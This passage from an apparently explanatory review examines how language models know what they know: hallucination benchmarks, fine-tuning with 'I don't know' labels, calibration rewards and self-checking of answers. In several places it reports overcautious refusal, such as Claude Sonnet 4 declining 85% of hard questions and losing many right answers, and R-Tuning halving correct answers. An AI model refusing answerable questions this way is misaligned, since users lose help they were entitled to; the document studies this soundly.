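| Gemma 3 27B | 10% | 90% | 99% |

The word "signature" fits Anthropic, whose models all have rates below 50%, but it fits the other two developers poorly. OpenAI's models range from 4% to 98%, and two Gemma models of the same size, one generation apart, have rates of 23% and 99%. The generation and the particular model evidently matter as much as the company. Since size and knowledge change little between some of these models, post-training is the most likely cause, although the benchmark can't confirm it.

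In OpenAI's own PersonQA results, o3 also declined to answer less often than o1 and made more errors. Li used different questions and has no stake in either model, so the change was probably real and not a quirk of OpenAI's test.

### Caution with and without discrimination

Comparing models with similar accuracy reveals the most about self-knowledge. GPT-4.1 and o3 both got about half of the hard questions right, but GPT-4.1 got almost all the rest wrong, while o3 declined to answer about 40% of the rest. If the two models know about the same amount, o3 avoided 19 errors per 100 questions and lost almost no right answers.

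The contrast is even sharper in the hardest tier, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 each got 20% of the questions right, but GPT-5.5 got 72% wrong and Fable 5 only 20%. Fable 5 was right on half the questions it answered. If it had declined at random, it would have known half the answers in the whole tier, but the best of the 201 models got only 28% right. Fable 5 must therefore have been declining mostly questions whose answers it didn't know.

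Claude Sonnet 4's results are a reason not to treat all refusals this way. On the fifth tier, it refused 85% of the questions, got 15% right and got 1% wrong. Its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15%, got 77% right and got only 8% wrong. Li's own results therefore don't support his description of the older model as bluffing on the questions that the newer one refuses.

If Sonnet 4 stored about as many facts as its predecessor, its refusals eliminated 62 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 7 wrong ones. That is a very poor tradeoff, even though it gave Sonnet 4 one of the lowest hallucination rates in the table. Sonnet 4 may also have stored fewer facts. Li acknowledges that he can't measure what a model would have answered if it hadn't refused, and he treats his size estimates for such models as lower bounds.

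The mini and nano versions of GPT-5 pose the same problem. Their rates of about 4% to 5% show that OpenAI can train small models to decline obscure questions reliably. GPT-5 mini got 12% of the hard questions right and 4% wrong. If it had declined at random, it would have been able to get about three-quarters of all the hard questions right, which is implausible, so it clearly had some ability to tell which ones it could answer. But many of the questions are recognisably obscure, such as those about little-known researchers, and a model could learn to decline that kind of question without any sense of whether it knew the particular answer.

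### Longer answers reverse the order of sizes

Models can easily decline short questions because the reply contains only one claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the design and results of HalluHard, which tests longer answers in conversation. Researchers at EPFL in Switzerland and two German research institutes wanted a harder test partly because models with web search were already close to the maximum score on SimpleQA. GPT-5 Thinking with web search reached 95.1%, and about 3% of SimpleQA's own answers may be wrong.

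HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. For each, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. HalluHard checks whether each source the tested model cites exists and supports the claim. A claim with a real source but invented details still counts as a hallucination.

Without web search, the average hallucination rates were:

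| GPT-5 family | Rate | Claude family | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | Haiku | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | Sonnet | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | Opus | 60.0% |

Within each family, the larger models did better. GPT-5.2 Thinking is also newer than GPT-5, so its lead doesn't come from size alone. The other comparisons reverse the order in Li's benchmark, where GPT-5 nano's rate was about 5% and GPT-5's was 39%. Haiku 4.5 likewise had one of the lower rates on AA-Omniscience.

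The two results are compatible. A small model can learn to reply "I don't know" when asked for a single obscure fact. When asked to explain a legal question with supporting cases, it has to detect gaps in its knowledge repeatedly as it writes, and declining the whole request would be unhelpful. Broader knowledge helps directly here because it makes more of the claims true. HalluHard's rates depend on both how much a model knows and how often it withholds doubtful claims, so they can't show that larger models have better self-knowledge. They do show that a model with a low rate on short questions can still be unreliable in long answers.

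The Decoder reports that models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims, which left more room for error, and that DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its chat model. In most subjects, the hallucination rate rose in later turns as models built on their own earlier mistakes. The exception was programming, perhaps because its follow-up questions were narrower. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in the first turn appeared again later.

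Web search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to 30%, mainly by giving it real sources. On research questions, the share of its references that failed the existence check fell from 38.6% to 7%, and the share of its claims that their sources didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, only 6.4% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's references failed the check, but sources didn't support 51.6% of its claims. A model can evidently look up a document and still add details without detecting that they aren't in it.

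### Invented subjects and obscure ones

HalluHard also includes a smaller experiment with 350 short questions. Some were about things that don't exist, and others were about real but obscure things, such as rarely cited papers and works in local galleries. Models tended to decline the questions about nonexistent things and gave false answers much more often about the obscure ones.

The researchers' explanation is that the training text contains fragments about an obscure subject, enough to make it seem familiar but not enough to supply the answer. An invented subject matches nothing in the training text, so a model has a clearer signal to decline. This suggests that some models respond to whether they recognise the subject, not whether they know the fact. If so, a benchmark built from invented names would overstate their self-knowledge.

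Li similarly found that models gave wrong answers 37% to 47% of the time on questions about founding and opening years, compared with less than 1% on capitals. Capitals are much easier, which must explain part of the gap. But Li also found that models were better at naming prominent institutions and landmarks than at dating them. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few mention the year it opened, so the model recognises the bridge while any plausible year will fit the sentence.

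### Why one model gets different rates

Such differences may explain why the benchmarks give different results for the same model. The next table compares hallucination rates for four models that appear in both AA-Omniscience and Li's benchmark.

| Model | AA-Omniscience, November 2025 | Li's three hardest tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49% | 7%, or 17% with reasoning |
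| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 81% | 39% |

The four models rank in nearly the same order on both tests, but every rate is more than twice as high on AA-Omniscience. Some difference between the tests must be shifting all four rates in the same direction.

The general instructions don't explain why the rates are higher on AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues tell every model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, which should make the rates lower than Li's, since Li's general prompt includes no such instruction. Reasoning settings don't seem to explain the result for GPT-5 either, because its rate in Li's benchmark was 39% without the thinking mode and 40% with it.

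The questions may explain the difference better. About 43% of the questions in Li's three hardest tiers, before he removed faulty ones, were about computer scientists, many of whom a model may never have encountered. Each of these questions also invites the model to say that it doesn't know the person. AA-Omniscience more often asks for a precise detail about something familiar, such as which version of a popular programming library introduced a feature. In the HalluHard experiment, partly familiar subjects were the ones that led models to make things up. No one has swapped the prompts while keeping the questions the same, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

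The disagreement about Gemini 3 has another cause. On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer only 1% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 97%. In Li's benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 96%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had only 28%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a later model and may decline more often. It was also one of the six models Li used to sort the questions. The sixth tier consists of questions it had answered correctly, so nearly all of its failures fall in the seventh, where it declined about 65% of the questions and got 24% wrong. Its rate therefore describes its behaviour on the most obscure questions, where a model should most easily detect that it lacks the answer.

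## Experiments that train models to report what they know

The benchmarks suggest that post-training explains much of the difference in how often models decline to answer, but they can't isolate its effect. In a training experiment, researchers train copies of one model on different data or rewards and keep everything else the same, so a large difference between the copies should come from the training.

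Training can change how confident a model must be before it answers, improve its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or do both. It can also make a model decline questions it would have answered correctly, so a fall in wrong answers should be weighed against the correct answers lost.

### New facts and forgotten ones

Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by people or other models. Some of these answers contain facts the model never learned in pretraining. Researchers had long suspected that such examples teach the model to make things up, because they reward it for stating facts it hasn't learned.

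Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different sets of worked examples, and counted a fact as unknown if no answer was right. They then trained copies of the model on question-and-answer sets of the same size but with different proportions of unknown facts.

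The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised everything, they did a great deal of harm. A copy trained only on unknown facts fell from 96% to 56% on questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly, while a copy trained only on well-known facts stayed at 98%.

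The damage also extended to types of questions that weren't in the training data. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that weren't based on what it knew.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models but supports a different explanation. Accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93% as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

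They then taught the model invented facts about places, some with city-like names, such as Bergadena, and others with random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb42. The city-like names led to errors about real cities such as Milan, while the identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. If the model were learning a habit of answering without any basis, both kinds of names should have done similar damage, so new facts seem to interfere mainly with stored facts about similar things.

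Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the damage by adding a penalty when the model's output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier version. This reduced the damage from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

These errors look more like forgetting than a loss of self-knowledge. The experiments required an answer to every question, so they can't show whether the model could identify which facts it had forgotten.

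### Where the "I don't know" labels go

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown training questions, which made up half of the set, with "I don't know". The table shows the results on new questions when training stopped early. The second row is calculated from the share of questions answered and the accuracy on them.

| Training label for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
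|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

Per 100 questions, the second copy gave 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. If it had declined 41% of the questions at random, it would have lost about 18 right answers. It was therefore more cautious, but it also had some ability to distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Because the first copy never declined, the experiment doesn't show whether training created that ability or gave the model a way to use a signal it already had.

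Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how such labels work. When a training question is unfamiliar, a model has trouble learning the specific answer, but it can still reduce its training penalty by learning what kind of response unfamiliar questions usually get. That kind of response becomes its default.

Researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The model trained on this set still tended to choose the right letter on familiar test questions, but as the questions became less familiar, its answers approached an even split between B and C.

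They then trained three copies of the model on trivia questions. They trained the first on the correct answer to every question, and the second on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar ones. They trained the third on "I don't know" equally often, but for randomly chosen questions. On unfamiliar test questions, the first copy made up answers and the second increasingly declined to answer. The third declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

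The third copy is the important control because it had learned to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. The number of "I don't know" labels affects how often a model declines to answer. How well it distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't depends on whether the labels are attached to questions that this particular model can't answer.

The labels have to come from the model being trained. Labels from a stronger model require the student to answer some questions whose answers only the stronger model knows, which rewards it for inventing things, while labels from a weaker model teach the student to decline questions it could have answered.

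Labels from another model would still be better than random ones, because models tend to find the same questions hard, as Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models suggests. But a model trained on them can only learn which questions are hard in general, not where its knowledge differs from the other model's.

Developers have used the model's own answers in this way. Meta describes its procedure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024):

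1. Take a passage from the pretraining text and have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
2. Sample several answers from Llama 3 without showing it the passage.
3. Have Llama 3 check those answers against the passage.
4. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal and use that as the training reply.

The passage comes from the pretraining text, so the model has had a chance to learn the fact, and the sampled answers show whether it did. But this is a description of a procedure, not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how much the refusals improved discrimination.

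Microsoft used a similar method for phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the training data paired questions the model usually got right with the correct answer, and questions it usually got wrong with a refusal. During post-training, the model answered a smaller share of SimpleQA questions wrongly, but its summary score, F, also fell. F rewards even very poor guesses when a model knows few of the answers.

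In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) built preference rankings from the model's own answers instead of using fixed replies. They sampled several answers to each question and used them to sort the questions into known, unknown and mixed. They ranked a correct answer above an expression of uncertainty for known questions, and uncertainty above a made-up answer for unknown ones. For mixed questions, they ranked a correct answer first, uncertainty second and a made-up answer last.

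They then trained a reward model, which scores replies, to reproduce these rankings and used it to train the original model. Across five chat models, the reward models' accuracy was 82% to 89% on unknown questions but only 58% to 78% on mixed ones. This kind of training is therefore least reliable on facts that a model half remembers, where the model most needs help deciding whether to answer.

### When knowledge changes and the judgement doesn't

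A model's labels also go out of date when it learns new facts. Fu and colleagues taught seven models new facts and measured their answerability judgements again. They then trained the judgement separately, using "yes" and "no" labels based on whether the updated model answered correctly. The table is calculated from the changes they report.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after new facts | AUROC, before | AUROC, after new facts | AUROC, after judgement training |
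|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Learning facts raised accuracy in all seven models but lowered AUROC in six. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's AUROC fell almost to chance, even though the model answered 12 more questions per 100 correctly. Judgement training then raised every model's AUROC above its original value and preserved nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

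But better discrimination sometimes came with more false claims. Before any of this training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "yes", meaning that it could answer the question, for 50% of the questions it got wrong. After both stages, that share had risen to 79%, even though its discrimination had improved from an AUROC of 0.762 to 0.830. A likely reason is that learning the new facts made most of the training questions answerable, so most of the labels were "yes".

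Fu and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained the judgement of the smallest Qwen model without first teaching it new facts. The model then said "no" to essentially every question, including all those it got right. Yet its AUROC rose from 0.519 to 0.732, because its probability of "yes" was still higher for the questions it could answer. A researcher who looked only at the replies would wrongly conclude that the training had destroyed the model's self-knowledge. The training did lower the model's accuracy, from 20% to 6%.

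In a separate experiment, they gave Qwen2.5-7B three rounds of new facts. One version of the judgement was trained after the first round and then frozen, and another was retrained after every round. On questions outside the training data, this is what happened:

| Round | Frozen: AUROC | Frozen: "yes" when wrong | Retrained: AUROC | Retrained: "yes" when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 46% | 0.798 | 46% |
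| 2 | 0.776 | 69% | 0.800 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.754 | 75% | 0.797 | 20% |

Even labels from the same model become unreliable once its knowledge changes. The frozen judgement lost only some of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, but its threshold shifted so far that it classified three-quarters of the wrong answers as correct. A developer who checked only AUROC would miss most of this decline.

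Fu and colleagues developed a three-stage procedure to prevent this. They first teach the model facts by correcting only the wrong words in its own replies. Next, they train it to judge whether it can answer a question, using labels from several points during that learning, so the same question can be labelled "no" early on and "yes" later. Finally, they reward the model for reasoning briefly, judging whether it can answer, and then either answering or explaining why it can't.

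On new trivia questions, this training raised Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC from 0.688 to 0.809. If the model answered only when it judged that it could, the original would give 59 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, and the trained version 57 right and 13 wrong. Most of the improvement therefore comes from better distinguishing questions the model can answer from those it can't, with few right answers lost. However, a simpler method of training this judgement reached an AUROC of 0.810 on a model that hadn't learned new facts, although accuracy fell by 5 points. The main benefit of the longer procedure is that it keeps the judgement up to date as the model learns.

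Training also narrows the gap between sizes. In the tests that required answers to match the reference exactly, the six Qwen2.5 models had AUROCs from 0.523 to 0.812 before training and from 0.801 to 0.855 after training the judgement alone. Even the smallest models evidently had information that could separate many of their right answers from their wrong ones, but before training they didn't use it when asked whether they could answer.

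LLaMA-2 was an exception. Neither fact training nor judgement training improved its judgements at 7 or 13 billion parameters, and the AUROC was 0.500 after each. Fu and colleagues suggest that labels based on correctness may not be enough to bring out a useful signal in these models. But Kang and colleagues did get Llama 2 7B to decline unfamiliar questions selectively, so the failure may come from the way Fu and colleagues asked the question or from their training settings. The settings mattered for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell to 9% at one learning rate but stayed at 74% at half that rate.

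### Rewards for declining and for honest confidence

Training with fixed labels teaches a model to give specified responses, whereas training with rewards lets it try different responses and learn which are rewarded most. The relative size of the rewards therefore determines how confident the model must be to answer rather than say it doesn't know.

Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with two versions of the same trivia training. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but the first version gave −3 for "I don't know" and the second gave 0. Under the first rule, a guess is never worse than declining, so the model should always guess. Under the second, it should answer only when it is more than 60% confident, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first rule made more random guesses,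 and the one trained on the second declined more often. Both started from the same model, so a 3-point change in the reward for "I don't know" was enough to shift it from guessing to abstaining.

A reward can also apply to the confidence that a model states, so that it doesn't have to choose between answering and declining. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a model reason, answer and then give a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

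$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is:

$$E[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The final term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so a model earns the most by stating its actual chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model can't gain that way either.

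The remaining *p*² rewards discrimination as well as accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% averages 0.36. A model with the same accuracy that states 90% for half of its answers and 30% for the other half, and is right that often in each half, averages (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. The model always answers, so no right answers are lost to refusal, and the user decides how much confidence is enough. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports much better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

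Better calibration does not necessarily mean that a model has become better at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Park and colleagues tested an existing calibration training method on Qwen2.5-3B. Calibration error fell from 73% to 2%, but AUROC, which measures discrimination, rose only from 0.601 to 0.640, because the model had mostly learned to state lower confidence.

### Rewarding the answer and the judgement together

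Park and colleagues wanted to improve discrimination directly. They ask a model a question in one conversation and, in another, whether it knows the answer. Ordinary training calculates how to change a model's weights from one conversation at a time, so it can't easily reward agreement between the two. They therefore used an evolution strategy, which only needs a score for the model's overall behaviour:

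1. Make many copies of the model and add small random changes to the weights of each.
2. Give every copy both kinds of question and score its replies.
3. Move the original model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best.
4. Repeat.

A copy gets one point for a right answer and one for a judgement that matches the outcome. If it has probability *p* of being right, saying "yes" scores 2*p* on average and saying "no" scores 1, so "yes" scores higher only when *p* is above 0.5. The point for correctness proved necessary. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer every question with "I don't know" and to say that it didn't know the answer, which was consistent but useless.

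The table shows the trivia results. The last three columns are counts per 100 questions, and the last two are calculated from the paper's error rates. A d′ of 0 means chance performance, and a d′ of 1 means moderate discrimination.

| Model, before → after training | d′ | Right answers | Said "yes" but answered wrongly | Said "no" but answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.20 → 0.93 | 43 → 42 | 29 → 14 | 18 → 18 |
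| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.29 → 1.02 | 36 → 51 | 10 → 15 | 27 → 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 → 0.94 | 50 → 61 | 12 → 19 | 26 → 12 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.04 → 0.92 | 47 → 56 | 10 → 15 | 37 → 17 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.20 → 0.89 | 54 → 56 | 6 → 17 | 45 → 15 |

Discrimination improved in all five models. In the smallest Qwen model, false claims to know fell by half, and the number of right answers it claimed not to know stayed the same. The other four started with very high thresholds for saying "yes". Training lowered those thresholds, so the models made more false claims to know but claimed not to know far fewer of their right answers. Counting only false claims would therefore make four of the five models look worse after training.

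GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 on the same measure and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95. The 3-billion-parameter model's result shows that training can give a small model quite good judgement about what it knows, even when it knows little. It is still not the equal of the other two, since they answered 85% and 93% of the questions correctly and d′ doesn't fully remove the effect of ability.

Part of the smallest model's gain came from making its replies agree with its probabilities. Its AUROC rose only from 0.67 to 0.75. Assuming normal distributions, as d′ does, the initial AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6. Its "yes" and "no" replies had a d′ of only 0.20, so its probabilities carried more information than its replies.

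### How far the training carries over

A model might learn to handle one form of question without getting better at judging what it knows in general. Park and colleagues therefore tested the models with a prompt they had not used in training, which told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the choice to answer or decline matched correctness on 78% of questions, up from 60%.

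After training, the models declined some questions that they could answer. The trained 3-billion-parameter model got 51% of the questions right when it had to answer but 41% when it could decline, a loss of about one in five of its right answers. The original model lost almost none, because it hardly ever declined a question that it could answer. The trained 7-billion-parameter model lost less, falling from 61% to 57%.

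The English training also carried over to other languages, though less strongly. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, d′ rose from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish, compared with the 0.93 it reached on English trivia. The Korean result is uncertain because the model got only 2% to 3% of those questions right, leaving few right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

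In another test, Park and colleagues taught the same model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then gave it the judgement training on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although the judgement training included none of them. Here the model learned the new facts before its judgement was trained, so the result need not conflict with the earlier one, in which a frozen judgement went out of date. There is a separate dispute about whether the model was detecting stored facts or something else about the questions.

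R-Tuning, an earlier method that teaches a model to refuse questions outside its knowledge, transferred poorly in the same study. Park and colleagues applied it to the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and average precision, R-Tuning's own measure, rose from 15% to 93%. But when they asked the model separately whether it knew each answer, d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, slightly worse than chance, and accuracy fell from 43% to 21%.

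The judgement still matched the outcome 78% of the time, up from 60%, but a model that got 21% of the questions right and always answered "no" would reach 79%. The training had apparently made the model more cautious without making it better at telling what it knew from what it didn't, and the number of right answers fell by half. Researchers proposing a rival method did this rerun and tested the model with a question that R-Tuning doesn't train, so the result is better evidence of how narrow the learned behaviour was than of how well R-Tuning works in its intended form.

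Finally, Park and colleagues compared two models of the same size from different generations of the Qwen family. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B had a d′ of 0.90 and Qwen1.5-14B had only 0.21. After the same training, they scored 0.95 and 0.88. The older model's initially poor self-knowledge can't have come from too few parameters. It also wasn't simply a result of knowing less, since after training the older model still answered only 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 76% for the newer model.

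## Asking a model to check an answer it has given

Before a model answers, it can only predict how well it will do. Once it has answered, it can check the answer, which can be much easier than finding one. For example, working out whether 9,677 is prime takes many steps, but a single multiplication shows that it does not equal 13 × 745. The advantage is less obvious for facts, which can't be checked by calculation. Still, a person who can't recall a name may recognise that a suggested one is wrong, and a model might do the same.

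### Invented references

Invented references made a good early test because anyone can look up a title. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked six models for existing references on 200 computer science topics, collecting 1,000 titles from each. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search found no match. GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles, ChatGPT 60% and GPT-3 74%. The Llama 2 chat models invented 66% at 70 billion parameters, 77% at 13 billion and 68% at 7 billion.

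The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. They asked directly, ten times, whether the paper exists and used the share of "yes" replies as the score. They also asked indirectly, in three separate conversations, who wrote the paper, then had the model estimate how far the lists of names agreed. A model can easily repeat a false "yes", but it usually changes a made-up list of names when asked again. In one example, a model asked twice who wrote "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" gave two lists with no name in common.

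Both methods separated real titles from invented ones well for GPT-4, with an AUROC of 0.887 for the plain direct question and 0.878 for the indirect one. The indirect question worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2. Neither method was effective for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama had the worst results. Larger models were therefore generally better at recognizing invented titles, although each model judged its own titles and so faced a different test.

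The indirect question fails when an invented title suggests a particular author. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. In all three conversations it named Hillier and Lieberman as the authors, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check also wrongly flags some real titles as invented, because a model may recognise a title without having stored its authors.

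Newer models still invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates from 10.2% to 98.4%, with an average of 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026. Among models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest always produced the fewest verifiable references. These figures don't measure how well models recognise invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), which covers ten models from seven providers, found that repetition was still a useful check, since references were less likely to be invented if a model gave them repeatedly or if several models agreed on them.

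### A wrong answer and the claims that support it

A model can also produce a false claim because of something it has just written. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third whether a series of flights connected two cities.

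ChatGPT began its reply with "yes" or "no" 98% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 96% of the time. But the prime and flight questions take several steps to work out, and a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes its first word, so that word is often a guess. The guess stays in the text, and the most natural way to continue after "no" is to justify it. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 wasn't prime because it equalled 13 × 745. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly replied that it was not.

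The table shows how often each model answered wrongly, and how often it then rejected its own false supporting claim in a separate conversation.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Prime numbers | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 69% | 87% | 74% |
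| Average | 60% | 67% | 83% | 87% |

These recognition rates cover only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would score 100%. Recognising a false reason is also easier than recognising a wrong answer, because a model can know that 13 isn't a factor of 9,677 without knowing that the number is prime.

When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the average error rate fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Most of the original errors evidently came from answering before reasoning through the question.

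### What a model can check against

To judge a factual claim, a model needs something in memory to compare it with. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tested this with 26,803 sentences about facts recorded in a database. Each model paraphrased a sentence to produce a true version, then changed one key term to produce a false one. For example, in a sentence about Paul Mounsey, a musician from Scotland, the model changed his country to Ireland. The model then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation.

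GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 22% of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58% when it first wrote out a chain of thought. GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same results, and Llama 3.1 70B improved from 52% to 69%. Part of GPT-3.5's gain came from flagging sentences more readily, since the paper's figures imply that the share of true sentences it wrongly flagged also rose, from about 4% to 11%. But it also got better at telling false sentences from true ones, with d′ rising from about 1.0 to 1.4. Writing out the relevant facts apparently gave the model more to compare the sentence with.

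With chain of thought, GPT-3.5 caught more than 80% of false sentences about geography and companies, but fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment. Kadotani and colleagues also divided the facts into 20 groups by how often people viewed the relevant Wikipedia pages. Detection tended to be better for the more popular groups, with a rank correlation of 0.57. They conclude that a model can detect hallucinations if it has stored enough knowledge about the subject.

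That conclusion is less encouraging than it sounds, because a model is least likely to hallucinate about subjects it knows well. The researchers also asked for the false sentences rather than collecting errors that models had made unprompted. To test whether models might make the same errors on their own, they blanked out the false term and had a model fill the gap. It chose the same false term 3.2% of the time, compared with 0.8% expected by chance. Kadotani and colleagues take this as support for their method, but the model chose a different term about 97% of the time. The 58% is better read as a fact-checking score than as the share of its own real mistakes that GPT-3.5 would catch.

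### Accepting its own mistakes

Early attempts to have models find their real mistakes often failed. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) lists several studies in which models could neither detect nor correct them. Models do better in more recent studies, but they still strongly tend to accept wrong answers.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B more than 7,000 trivia questions, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It got about three-quarters of the questions right, so for every 100 questions it rejected about 8 wrong answers and fewer than 2 right ones, but accepted 17 wrong ones. Gemma's rejection of an answer was therefore quite reliable evidence that the answer was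 wrong, but its acceptance added little evidence that an answer was right.

Its d′ was 1.67, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 1.63. In Park and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B had a d′ of only 0.64 on trivia before training, when it had to judge whether it knew an answer without seeing one. The prompts and questions differed, so 1.63 and 0.64 aren't strictly comparable, but the large gap suggests that having an answer to inspect helps considerably.

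Kumaran and colleagues explain the benefit by comparing it to human memory, in which recalling a fact and recognising it are partly separate processes. Their results give this some support. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the confidence it had stated predicted which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.74), but the probability of the answer's words did not (0.48). The check therefore seems to use information that this probability doesn't contain.

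Gemma usually couldn't correct the errors it detected. When it replaced a wrong answer, the new answer was right only about a third of the time. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers it hadn't written. Its d′ was 2.57 for the most plausible of these and 5.08 for answers unrelated to the question. One possible reason is that models treat text in their own replies differently from text in the user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical errors, some as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, in one place or the other. Across 14 open models, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply (a drop from 80% to about 28%, for example). The reduction was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

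Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89% of the gap, which shows that the models already had the ability to correct these errors. Tsui suggests that ordinary post-training data contain almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 such examples closed 76% of the gap.

But Tsui had planted those errors. When he took mistakes that the models had made naturally and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models therefore miss most of their real mistakes even when they have no reason to treat them as their own.

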